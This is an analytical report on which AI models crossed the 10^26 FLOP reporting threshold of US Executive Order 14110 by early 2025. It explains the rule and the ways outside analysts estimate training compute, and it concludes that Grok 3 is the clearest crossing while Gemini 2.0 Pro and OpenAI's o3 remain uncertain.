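# Which AI models crossed the 10^26 FLOP US reporting threshold by early 2025

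## The reporting rule and how training compute is counted

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. Section 4.2 required companies to tell the US government about any AI model they were training, or planned to train, using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The public does not know which models had crossed the threshold by early 2025, because developers seldom publish their training compute and outsiders cannot read the companies' own reports, which might settle the matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that was to collect the reports, explained in the Federal Register (2024) that it treats such submissions as confidential under the Defense Production Act. That law forbids publishing them unless the President decides that withholding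 them harms the national defense. Everyone else has to estimate, and the estimates depend on what counts as training and what counts as an operation.

### What 10^26 operations means

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training finds good values for the weights by repeatedly feeding the model examples, measuring the error in each output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error. A training run is this process carried out once from start to finish, and for a leading model it uses thousands of chips for weeks or months.

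Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict text or other data. Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant, or into one that reasons at length before it answers. This stage includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip or cluster of chips performs per second.

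Section 3(m) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", and the threshold also counts operations on whole numbers. Read literally, "assignment" would include storing a value, which engineers do not normally count. BIS moved closer to ordinary practice in its 2024 proposal, which counts a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step inside a neural network, as two operations. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, uses the same convention, so the official count and the best-known outside estimates share a unit. Neither adjusts for numerical precision. A multiplication of two 8-bit numbers counts as much as one of two 32-bit numbers, though it takes far less computing power.

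The threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred trillion trillion operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold is roughly five times that amount.

A cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, the level at which the order required companies to report the hardware itself, would take between eleven and twelve days to perform 10^26 operations at that speed. Real runs lose time to memory and network delays. Epoch AI puts their typical speed at 30 to 50 percent of the peak, so the same cluster would need between 23 and 39 days. In September 2024 BIS wrote that the 10^26 threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use".

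### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of the executive order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require, within 90 days, reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". Section 3(k) defined a dual-use foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, learns from broad data, generally without human labels, and works across many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. One of the order's examples was helping non-experts build biological weapons. A model could meet the definition even if it had safety features to block such uses.

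The company had to report its current and planned training, and how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the finished weights, and how they were protected. Finally, it had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to behave harmfully, and explain what it had done in response.

A definition based on danger is hard to apply before a model exists, so the order required the Secretary to translate it into measurable conditions and keep them up to date. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and a separate test for large computing clusters.

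A developer that trained a huge model and kept it in-house had the same reporting duty as one that sold it to the public. Section 4.2(a), which lists the reports, required companies to disclose "ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing, or producing dual-use foundation models". It does not contain the words "release" or "deploy".

The interim test refers to a model that "was trained" above the threshold, so a lawyer could argue that companies had no duty to report until a model's training compute had passed 10^26 FLOP. That reading would have left the requirement to report planned training with almost nothing to apply to. BIS took the broader view in its draft rule, which would have covered any company that "engages in, or plans, within six months, to engage in" a run of that size.

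### The proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a one-time mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. On 11 September 2024 it published a proposed rule that would have required regular reporting, and it took comments until 11 October.

Under the proposal, a company with a training run that met the reporting threshold, whether planned, under way or finished, would notify BIS by email every quarter. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. After filing, a company with nothing new to report would still have to confirm this every quarter for seven more quarters. The draft also made clear that post-training counted as training, which the order had left open. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and it named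 both pretraining and later fine-tuning with human feedback.

The rule rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government gather information from industry for national defense. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, observed that agencies had mostly used this power for one-off industry studies, and that critics thought the rule stretched an emergency statute to fit peacetime. He still thought the legal case for the rule was strong. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed comments asking for changes, with Anthropic requesting reports twice a year instead of every quarter, but neither objected to mandatory reporting itself. Bullock expected BIS to adopt some amended version soon, unless the next administration dropped the idea.

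BIS never made the rule final. The rule would have added section 702.7 to Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, but Part 702 still ended at section 702.6 on 20 July 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's continuously updated online edition. On his first day in office, Trump had revoked the Biden order on which the rule was based. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) included it in a list of 78 revocations and directed two White House officials to review agency actions under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them where appropriate.

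The phrase "had to report" needs some care because the order called for information "on an ongoing basis", but the process for ongoing reports existed only in draft. The only collection BIS described carrying out was the January 2024 survey.

Under a later Trump order, officials are instead to use classified benchmarks of cyber capabilities to help decide which systems are "covered frontier models," according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The order also states that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

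### Released, under way or reportable

People who ask which models crossed the 10^26 FLOP threshold by early 2025 may mean any of three questions, which have different answers: which models above the threshold were available to the public, which training runs above it were in progress (including any not known outside the company), or which runs a company had to report.

Suppose a US developer starts a training run in November 2024, passes 10^26 operations in early January 2025, and releases the model in March. A list of runs above the threshold on 20 January would include it, but a list of models released by that date would not. The duty to report would have arisen earlier, when the developer was planning the run. If BIS's reporting calendar had been in force, the developer would have declared the run in the notice due on 15 July 2024, which covered plans through 15 January 2025.

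The reporting duty did not match the set of models trained above the threshold. A company might report a planned run of this size and then cancel it, so that no model resulted. A foreign company with no US presence could release a model well above the threshold without reporting to BIS, since the draft rule applied only to US citizens and permanent residents, entities organized under US law, and people located in the United States. An American company that first planned a run in February 2025 also had no duty to report it, because the executive order had been revoked by then.

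Public lists are most useful for released models. Epoch AI's list of large models, for instance, includes those that developers have publicly disclosed. A count based on such a list is therefore a minimum for the number of runs covered by the rule. It probably misses the most runs in the last months before the revocation, when a run could be well advanced and still secret.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

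Four kinds of evidence bear on a model whose developer has not published its training compute:

- **Parameter and data counts.** If the developer has disclosed how many parameters the model has and how much data it learned from, a short formula gives the number of operations.
- **Hardware estimates.** The number of chips, multiplied by their peak speed, the share of that speed the run achieved and the length of the run, gives the same total by another route.
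- **Benchmark imputation.** An analyst takes models whose compute is known, fits a curve relating compute to test scores, and reads off the compute that would explain the new model's scores.
- **Developers' statements.** A remark about what a model cost, or how it compares with its predecessor, can narrow the range even when it contains no operation count.

When both methods are possible, Epoch AI prefers to calculate training compute from a model's parameters and data rather than from its hardware, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about how efficiently the chips ran. It uses benchmark scores to estimate compute when details about a model's design, data and hardware are scarce.

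Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, which its director describes in *What is Epoch?* (2025) as a nonprofit research group whose mission is to improve society's understanding of where AI is heading. Its database covers more than 3,700 models going back to 1950, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. When BIS wrote that the threshold exceeded virtually every model in use, it cited Epoch AI's tracking of large models in a footnote. The group's money comes mostly from grants and donations, but Epoch AI's *Support us* also discloses contracts with large AI companies, including Google, which trains some of the models in question.

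Each entry in the database has a confidence label, which stands for a wide range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. The right-hand columns below show what these ranges imply for the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

| Label | 90% range, in either direction | Estimate needed to put the whole range above 10^26 | Estimate needed to put the whole range below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | over 3 × 10^26 | under 3.3 × 10^25 |
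| Likely | factor of 10 | over 10^27 | under 10^25 |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | over 3.1 × 10^27 | under 3.2 × 10^24 |

Even with a Confident estimate of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the threshold, the true figure could still be below the threshold. A Speculative estimate near the threshold is, on its own, very weak evidence of whether the model crossed it.

Epoch AI's methods page gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative entry, because the compute estimate rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Read literally, that label allows anything from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the threshold. Epoch AI's separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP instead labels GPT-4 "low-precision" and uses "speculative" for weaker cases. The difference may be partly because a database label reflects the least certain of three recorded values (compute, parameter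 count and dataset size), so the compute figure can be more certain than its label suggests.

Epoch AI's totals also differ in scope from the count BIS intended. Epoch AI's main figure for a model includes its pretraining and that of any earlier model it builds on, but fine-tuning is recorded separately. The order's interim test covered all the computing power used to train a model, and BIS's draft definition of training expressly included the later stages. The gap is small when pretraining dominates. It grows when a developer uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, and a model could then exceed the government's threshold even if its pretraining alone did not. BIS's draft left that case unclear because it applied the threshold to a single "training run" and did not specify whether pretraining and a later round of reinforcement learning count as one run or two.

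## Llama, Gemini and the other large models of 2023 to early 2025

Estimates for most of the well-known models of this period fall well short of the threshold, so the details of how compute is counted don't affect the result. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and it gives a figure for 25 of them. Among models released in 2023 or 2024, the highest figure is for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at half the threshold. The uncertain cases are models without a figure, chiefly Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1 and o3.

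### Llama 3.1 405B, the best-documented case

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and described its training in unusual detail. Its technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. These two numbers are enough to calculate the training compute.

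Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which means that it uses all its parameters on every token. Predicting the next token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how much each weight contributed to the error. This backward pass costs about twice as much as the prediction, so it adds four operations per parameter. The total is six, which gives the formula that Epoch AI uses for language models:

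training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

If a developer runs through the same data more than once, each pass counts.

Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10^25. Meta may well have used the same formula, so the match is weak evidence, but the hardware provides a separate check. Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. In the main stage of training, with the full cluster running, each chip performed about 400 trillion operations per second, or 41 percent of its peak speed. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalog page that reproduces Meta's documentation, puts the training time for the 405B model at 30.84 million chip-hours. Multiplying the hours by the speed gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 17 percent more than the formula gives. Some of those hours may have produced no training, because chips in a cluster this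 size fail often. Meta's paper lists 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone.

By either method, training the model took less than half of 10^26 FLOP. To reach the threshold, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens, or run the full cluster at the same speed for about 177 days instead of the roughly 78 days implied by the reported chip-hours.

The figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP covers only pretraining, but BIS intended to count post-training too. To cross the threshold, the model would have needed another 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP of post-training, over one and a half times as much as pretraining. That is very unlikely, because Meta chose what it called a "relatively simple" post-training procedure and avoided more complex reinforcement learning methods, which it considered less stable and harder to scale.

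### How far short the other models fell

The table shows Epoch AI's training compute estimates for six prominent models. The last column gives 10^26 FLOP divided by the estimate. A model crossed the threshold only if its actual training compute was at least that many times the estimate.

| Model | Developer | Estimate (FLOP) | Confidence label | Main basis | Factor needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
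| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Hardware and training time | 4.8 |
| Grok-2 | xAI | 3.0 × 10^25 | High-precision | Hardware, training time and company statements | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision | Parameters and data | 2.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores and hardware | 2.0 |
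| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 (preliminary) | High-precision | Parameters and data | 1.9 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B have the same estimated training compute, but the two estimates are based on very different evidence. Meta published the numbers needed to calculate Llama's compute. OpenAI didn't do this for GPT-4o, so Epoch AI inferred its compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of about two on average. An error large enough to put GPT-4o above the threshold would be somewhat larger than average, but not extraordinary.

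Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, is closer still to the threshold. Epoch AI estimated its training compute from its test scores and what was known about the hardware, and if that estimate is too low by a factor of two, the model reached 10^26 FLOP. Both models were probably below the threshold, but the public record doesn't prove it. BIS, which had surveyed the developers, took a similar view in September 2024, but it cited Epoch AI's tracking, so its view is not fully independent evidence.

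Epoch AI's estimates for other large models of the period are lower. It estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, and 1.8 × 10^25 for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. Its estimate for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro is 1.6 × 10^25, about a third of the figure for the older Gemini 1.0 Ultra. A company's newer models do not always use more training compute, so release dates alone are a poor guide to which models crossed the threshold.

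### Llama 4 Behemoth

Behemoth has the highest estimate in the table, and its compute is also the easiest to miscalculate if the formula is applied carelessly. Meta previewed the model on 5 April 2025, while it was still in training. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), it has nearly two trillion parameters, but only 288 billion of them are active for any one token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, the network contains many specialized parts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

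The formula should use Behemoth's 288 billion active parameters, because the inactive ones aren't used to process a given token. With 30 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion, or about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Using all two trillion parameters would give 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly place Behemoth above the threshold.

Behemoth's training compute is uncertain mainly because Meta did not specify how many tokens the model would process. Meta wrote only that the overall training mixture for its Llama 4 models contained "more than 30 trillion tokens". Behemoth would have needed about 58 trillion to reach 10^26 FLOP.

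The hardware figures are less conclusive. Meta reported using 32,000 chips at 390 trillion operations per second each. At that rate, the cluster would perform 5.2 × 10^25 operations in about 48 days and pass the threshold after about 93. Meta did not give the length of the run, and three months would not be unusual. Meta also described large-scale reinforcement learning after pretraining, which would add an unknown amount of compute. The estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 therefore depends on Behemoth having been trained on roughly the amount of data that Meta mentioned.

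Meta never released Behemoth. In May 2025, *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the launch had slipped to "fall or later" because engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially. Analytics India Magazine later relayed a New York Times report that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal performance. Lockwood concludes in *Llama 4* that Meta abandoned the model.

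The dates are uncertain too. If pretraining took about 48 days, a run still in progress in early April could have begun well after the executive order was revoked on 20 January.

### The largest Chinese models

Chinese developers also trained models at the scale of GPT-4. Epoch AI uses test scores to estimate 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GLM-4-Plus, from the Beijing company Zhipu AI. It calculates 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for ByteDance's Doubao-pro and 1.1 × 10^25 for Huawei's Pangu Ultra from their parameters and training data. These models would have needed about three to nine times as much compute to reach the threshold.

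DeepSeek-V3, which drew wide attention after its release in December 2024, is much further below the threshold and does not appear on Epoch AI's list. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as models that used several times more compute, so strong test results in early 2025 were not good evidence of a training run above 10^26 FLOP.

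None of these developers would have appeared in BIS's reports for this work, however large the training runs, because the draft rule did not cover Chinese companies training models in China.

### How Epoch AI looked for large models

These estimates cover only the models that Epoch AI's search found. Epoch AI first reviewed all recent releases from the developers known to have enough hardware for very large training runs (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance). It checked other established developers more briefly. It also looked at the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

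Epoch AI searched public leaderboards and results on common tests of knowledge, mathematics and science to find large models from less familiar companies. It looked for any model that matched the weakest of three models known to have used at least 10^25 FLOP: the original GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Inflection-2, from the startup Inflection AI. For Chinese models, it also checked two leaderboards that focus on China and examined every model there that scored above systems known to be just under 10^25 FLOP.

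Video models have no standard tests, so Epoch AI assessed them separately by comparing them with Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported compute is slightly below 10^25 FLOP. It judged that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 had probably used more, because people preferred their output and both companies had more computing power. The comparison gives a rough lower limit on the two models' compute but no upper limit. Epoch AI found no publicly disclosed model above 10^25 FLOP in biology, audio or game-playing.

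Epoch AI believes another 22 models from the search were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but it cannot confidently rule out that they reached that level. They are unlikely to have crossed the US threshold, which is ten times higher.

Epoch AI automatically searches for new models every week and aims to add major ones within two weeks of release, so delay is not a serious problem either.

The larger gap is in models that companies never release. Behemoth is on the list only because Meta announced it before it was finished. The Decoder notes that Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, the larger model in its 3.5 series. Epoch AI's list has no entry for it, and no public information shows how much compute it used. A developer may also train a large model mainly to improve smaller ones, as Meta did when it used Behemoth to help train Llama 4 Maverick. If Meta had kept Behemoth secret, the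 public would have seen only Maverick, which has 17 billion active parameters.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at tens of millions of dollars, so a run above 10^26 would probably have cost hundreds of millions. Few companies could spend that much on one model, and most of them were already on Epoch AI's list of developers to check. A hidden run of that size is therefore more likely to be an unreleased model from a familiar company than a model from an unknown one.

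### Google's missing numbers

Among the familiar companies, Google is the hardest to assess against the threshold. It released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro in early February 2025, just over two weeks after the executive order was revoked, so most of the training must have happened while the order was in force. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed in March. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for either model but judges that both probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

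Epoch AI chose not to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute from its test scores because training methods improve over time. A newer model can reach a given score with less compute, so a comparison with older models would probably have produced too high a number. Epoch AI relied instead on two facts: Gemini 2.0 Pro performed at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Google had plenty of hardware. Neither fact sets an upper limit, so a true figure of either 2 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 FLOP would be consistent with the list.

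Google has not disclosed enough to show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the threshold. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which grades AI companies on openness, asked for the total compute used across all stages of training the final model, to only one significant figure. Google declined, arguing in its response, published in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, that exact operation counts, combined with other details, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". It also cited security risks. Google did not disclose the model's size, the amount of training data or the length of the run, so neither the formula nor a complete hardware estimate is possible.

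Google did disclose the type of chip. It trained Gemini 2.5 Pro on TPU v5p processors, which it designs itself, in "multiple" groups of 8,960 chips spread over several data centers. Each chip has a peak speed of about 459 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. If the run achieved 40 percent of that speed, the middle of the range that Epoch AI considers typical, the time needed to reach 10^26 FLOP depends on the number of groups:

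| Groups of 8,960 chips | Total chips | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17,920 | 352 |
| 4 | 35,840 | 176 |
| 8 | 71,680 | 88 |
| 16 | 143,360 | 44 |

Google would have needed almost a year with two groups, an unlikely length for a single run, and about three months with eight. The word "multiple" fits both cases, so Google's disclosure is compatible with a model well below the threshold or well above it.

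Some outside observers think Gemini 2.0 Pro exceeded 10^26 FLOP. In *Gemini 2.5 is the new SoTA*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter supposes that Google trained the model in a data center with 100,000 of the newer TPU v6e chips. The commenter treats these as about equal to 100,000 H100s and concludes that the model probably used as much compute as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. At the per-chip speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, 100,000 H100s would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. If the guess about the hardware is right, Gemini 2.0 Pro very probably crossed the threshold.

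However, the guess is based on the data centers Google was thought to have, not on any record of the training run. The same commenter finds Gemini 2.0 Pro disappointing for a model of that size and suggests Google may have considered it a failed run. A simpler explanation is that the model was smaller than the commenter thought.

The commenter also asks whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was a new model or the same base model as Gemini 2.0 Pro with better post-training. Google disclosed that it trained Gemini 2.5 Pro on v5p chips. If that disclosure covers pretraining and the two models share a base, the guess about Gemini 2.0 Pro's hardware is wrong. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had a new base, the disclosure is not evidence about the earlier model's hardware.

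Google had enough computing power for a training run above 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, it held more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon by the end of 2025. That comparison dates from almost a year after the period covered here, though, and companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments. Gemini 2.0 Pro is a serious candidate for a run of that size while the executive order was in force, but the evidence is too weak to count it.

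### OpenAI's reasoning models

The training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 is difficult to estimate for a different reason. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, and previewed o3 that month before releasing it in April 2025. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This extra work raises their test scores without adding to their training compute. Epoch AI therefore does not infer their training compute from their scores, since a curve fitted to ordinary models could overestimate it. Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

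Epoch AI concludes only that o1 and o3 probably used more than 10^25 FLOP, because OpenAI likely built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. It believes the smaller versions, such as o1-mini and o3-mini, probably used less than 10^25 FLOP.

Whether o1 or o3 could have passed 10^26 operations depends partly on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI used. If one of them started from GPT-4o, and Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4o is right, reinforcement learning would have had to supply another 6.2 × 10^25 to reach the threshold.

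In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempted answers, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and then trains on them, which takes another six. If both steps count, the total is eight. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, but for a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, the missing operations would correspond to roughly 19 trillion tokens of attempted answers. That is more text than Meta used to pretrain Llama, and a smaller model would need even more.

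BIS's draft also left open whether such reinforcement learning would count as a separate run, which would then have needed 10^26 operations by itself.

Under these assumptions, o1 was probably below the threshold. The conclusion is less certain for o3, which came later and may have had a larger base model or much more reinforcement learning.

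## Grok 3, the clearest crossing

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than four times the threshold and about nine times its figure for Llama 4 Behemoth. Epoch AI labels the estimate "high-precision". In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Grok 3 is the first model in the group's data above 10^26 FLOP. "First" here refers to release dates, and only to models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate.

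Trump revoked the executive order four weeks before Grok 3's release. Whether the order covered Grok 3's training run therefore depends on when xAI trained the model, as well as on how much compute it used.

### What xAI disclosed

xAI did not publish the number of parameters or the amount of training data. Epoch AI's data table, *Compute-intensive models*, has no figure for either. The formula that settles the case of Llama 3.1 is no help here, so the estimate has to start from the hardware and from what the company said about it.

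xAI trained Grok 3 on Colossus, a cluster it built in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Fortune (2024) reported that Colossus held 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and that xAI brought it online over the Labor Day weekend, which ended on 2 September 2024. Musk wrote that construction took 122 days "from start to finish". By coincidence, about the same length of time passed between the cluster's start and the end of Grok 3's pretraining, so it is easy to mistake the 122 days for the length of the training run, which xAI never disclosed.

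xAI also compared Grok 3's compute with that of earlier models. In early January 2025, Musk said pretraining had used ten times as much compute as Grok-2, as Shilov reported for Tom's Hardware. At the February launch, xAI researchers put the ratio at 10 to 15, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). xAI's written announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), claims "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models" but does not name those models. If xAI meant GPT-4o, Epoch AI's estimate for that model would put Grok 3 at 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

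### Working the estimate from the hardware

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or very nearly 10^15. Meta got 41 percent of that speed when it trained Llama 3.1, so 40 percent is a reasonable starting point, although a cluster six times as large is harder to keep busy. Suppose that xAI used all 100,000 chips for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Multiplying the chips, their peak speed, the share of it used and the time gives:

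100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

At these settings the cluster performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day and passes the threshold after 29 days.

The 90 days are only an illustration. The full cluster was available for about 120 days between early September and early January, when xAI finished pretraining. The table shows how much computation it could have done in that time with fewer chips running or with lower efficiency.

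| Average number of chips in use | Share of peak speed | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP | Total after 120 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50% | 23 | 5.2 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 40% | 29 | 4.1 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 30% | 39 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 50,000 | 40% | 58 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 50,000 | 30% | 77 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 25,000 | 30% | 154 | 0.8 × 10^26 |

Only the last row falls below the threshold. If its chips ran at 40 percent of peak speed, xAI would have missed the threshold only by using an average of fewer than about 24,000 of them over the four months, less than a quarter of the cluster it had just rushed to build. A shorter run would need more chips, but the whole cluster could have reached the threshold in one month.

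### Why Epoch AI's figure is higher

Epoch AI's exact figure for Grok 3 is 4.64 × 10^26 FLOP, about 50% more than the 90-day illustration. The accompanying note in *Compute-intensive models* lists the inputs: the training time on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, xAI's statement that Grok-2 used more compute than GPT-4, and a compute ratio of about 15 between Grok 3 and Grok-2.

The assumed ratio of Grok 3's training compute to Grok-2's seems to account for most of the difference. Epoch AI puts Grok-2 at 2.96 × 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying that by fifteen gives 4.4 × 10^26, close to Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3, and multiplying it by ten gives 3.0 × 10^26, close to the illustration. Musk's January statement supports the lower number, and the launch event supports anything between the two.

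The higher figure, 4.64 × 10^26 operations, is possible on the hardware, but only barely. At 40 percent of peak speed, the whole cluster would need 134 days, about two weeks more than the 120 available. At 45 percent, it would need almost exactly 120 days, with every chip working throughout. The figure would be easier to reach if some of the training happened before September or after early January, or if xAI used a faster number format.

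Other evidence suggests that Grok 3 took closer to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI scaled up from what it knew about Grok 3 to estimate that its successor, Grok 4, took 246 million chip-hours. At 40 percent of peak speed, that is about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 3 presumably took fewer. *Power & grid demand*, a page on a data-center tracking site that republishes Epoch AI's data, lists Grok 3 at 10^26.5, or about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That may reflect a downward revision, but the figure is second-hand and conflicts with the 4.6 × 10^26 on Epoch AI's own list.

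Buntz (2025), in *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3*, reported about 200 million chip-hours for Grok 3. That would be 83 days on 100,000 chips, or about 2.9 × 10^26 operations. He credited Wikipedia for the chip-hour figure, so it is weak evidence by itself.

The evidence on Grok 3's training compute fits a range of 3 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP better than the single figure of 4.64 × 10^26. The whole range is above the reporting threshold.

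### The comparison with Grok-2

Multiplying Grok-2's compute by ten is a partly circular check on the hardware estimate, because Epoch AI based its Grok-2 figure on xAI's statements comparing that model with GPT-4 and with Grok 3. An error in the ratio between the two Grok models could therefore affect both the Grok-2 figure and the Grok 3 estimate calculated from it.

Grok 3's compute is better estimated from GPT-4's. If Grok-2 took more compute than GPT-4, and Grok 3 took at least ten times as much as Grok-2, then Grok 3 took more than ten times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put Grok 3 above 2.1 × 10^26. Epoch AI's note on GPT-4 gives a 90 percent range of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, and ten times the bottom of that range is 8.2 × 10^25, slightly under the threshold. On these assumptions, Grok 3 could have stayed below 10^26 only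 if GPT-4 was near the bottom of its range, Grok-2 used barely more compute than GPT-4, and Grok 3 used about ten times as much as Grok-2 instead of fifteen.

Musk has given conflicting figures for the number of chips behind Grok-2. TweakTown's *Elon Musk says training next-gen Grok 3 will require 100,000 NVIDIA H100* quotes an earlier estimate of around 20,000. In Business Today's account of the launch event, an xAI engineer recalled that the company could barely keep 8,000 chips running at a time because of cooling and power problems, and Musk put the effective number at about 6,500.

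Moving from 8,000 chips to 100,000 is a 12.5-fold increase, and moving from 6,500 is about a 15-fold increase. Both are within the range of 10 to 15 times that xAI gave for compute. The two runs may have lasted about equally long, or xAI's figure may have described the size of the clusters rather than a count of operations. Buntz reported the ratio as a comparison between Colossus and xAI's previous supercomputer, whereas SiliconANGLE reported it as a comparison of the compute used in training.

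If the ratio only compares machines, it doesn't show how long xAI trained Grok 3. Musk's January statement was specifically about pretraining compute, which favors SiliconANGLE's reading. The hardware estimate doesn't use the ratio, so neither reading affects it.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

Every important input to the compute estimate comes from xAI or Musk, who was advertising the size of his cluster and had a reason to round up. In its analysis of Grok 4, Epoch AI calls xAI's public statements "often vague". But vagueness alone would not bring Grok 3 under the threshold. The estimate is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so xAI would have to have overstated its compute threefold.

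Epoch AI's database gives its Grok 3 entry the highest confidence label, Confident, which means a range of 1.5 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Even the bottom of that range is above the threshold. The top is not physically possible in 16-bit arithmetic within the four months, since 100,000 chips running at peak speed for 120 days would perform only about 10^27 operations.

Grok 3's Confident label is debatable. Epoch AI's methods page allows that label when the share of peak speed is the only number missing, but says that further gaps may lower an entry to Likely. For Grok 3, the length of the training run is also missing. A Likely label would put the lower end of the range at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the threshold. That would probably overstate the uncertainty, because the cluster would have had to sit mostly idle for the total to be that low.

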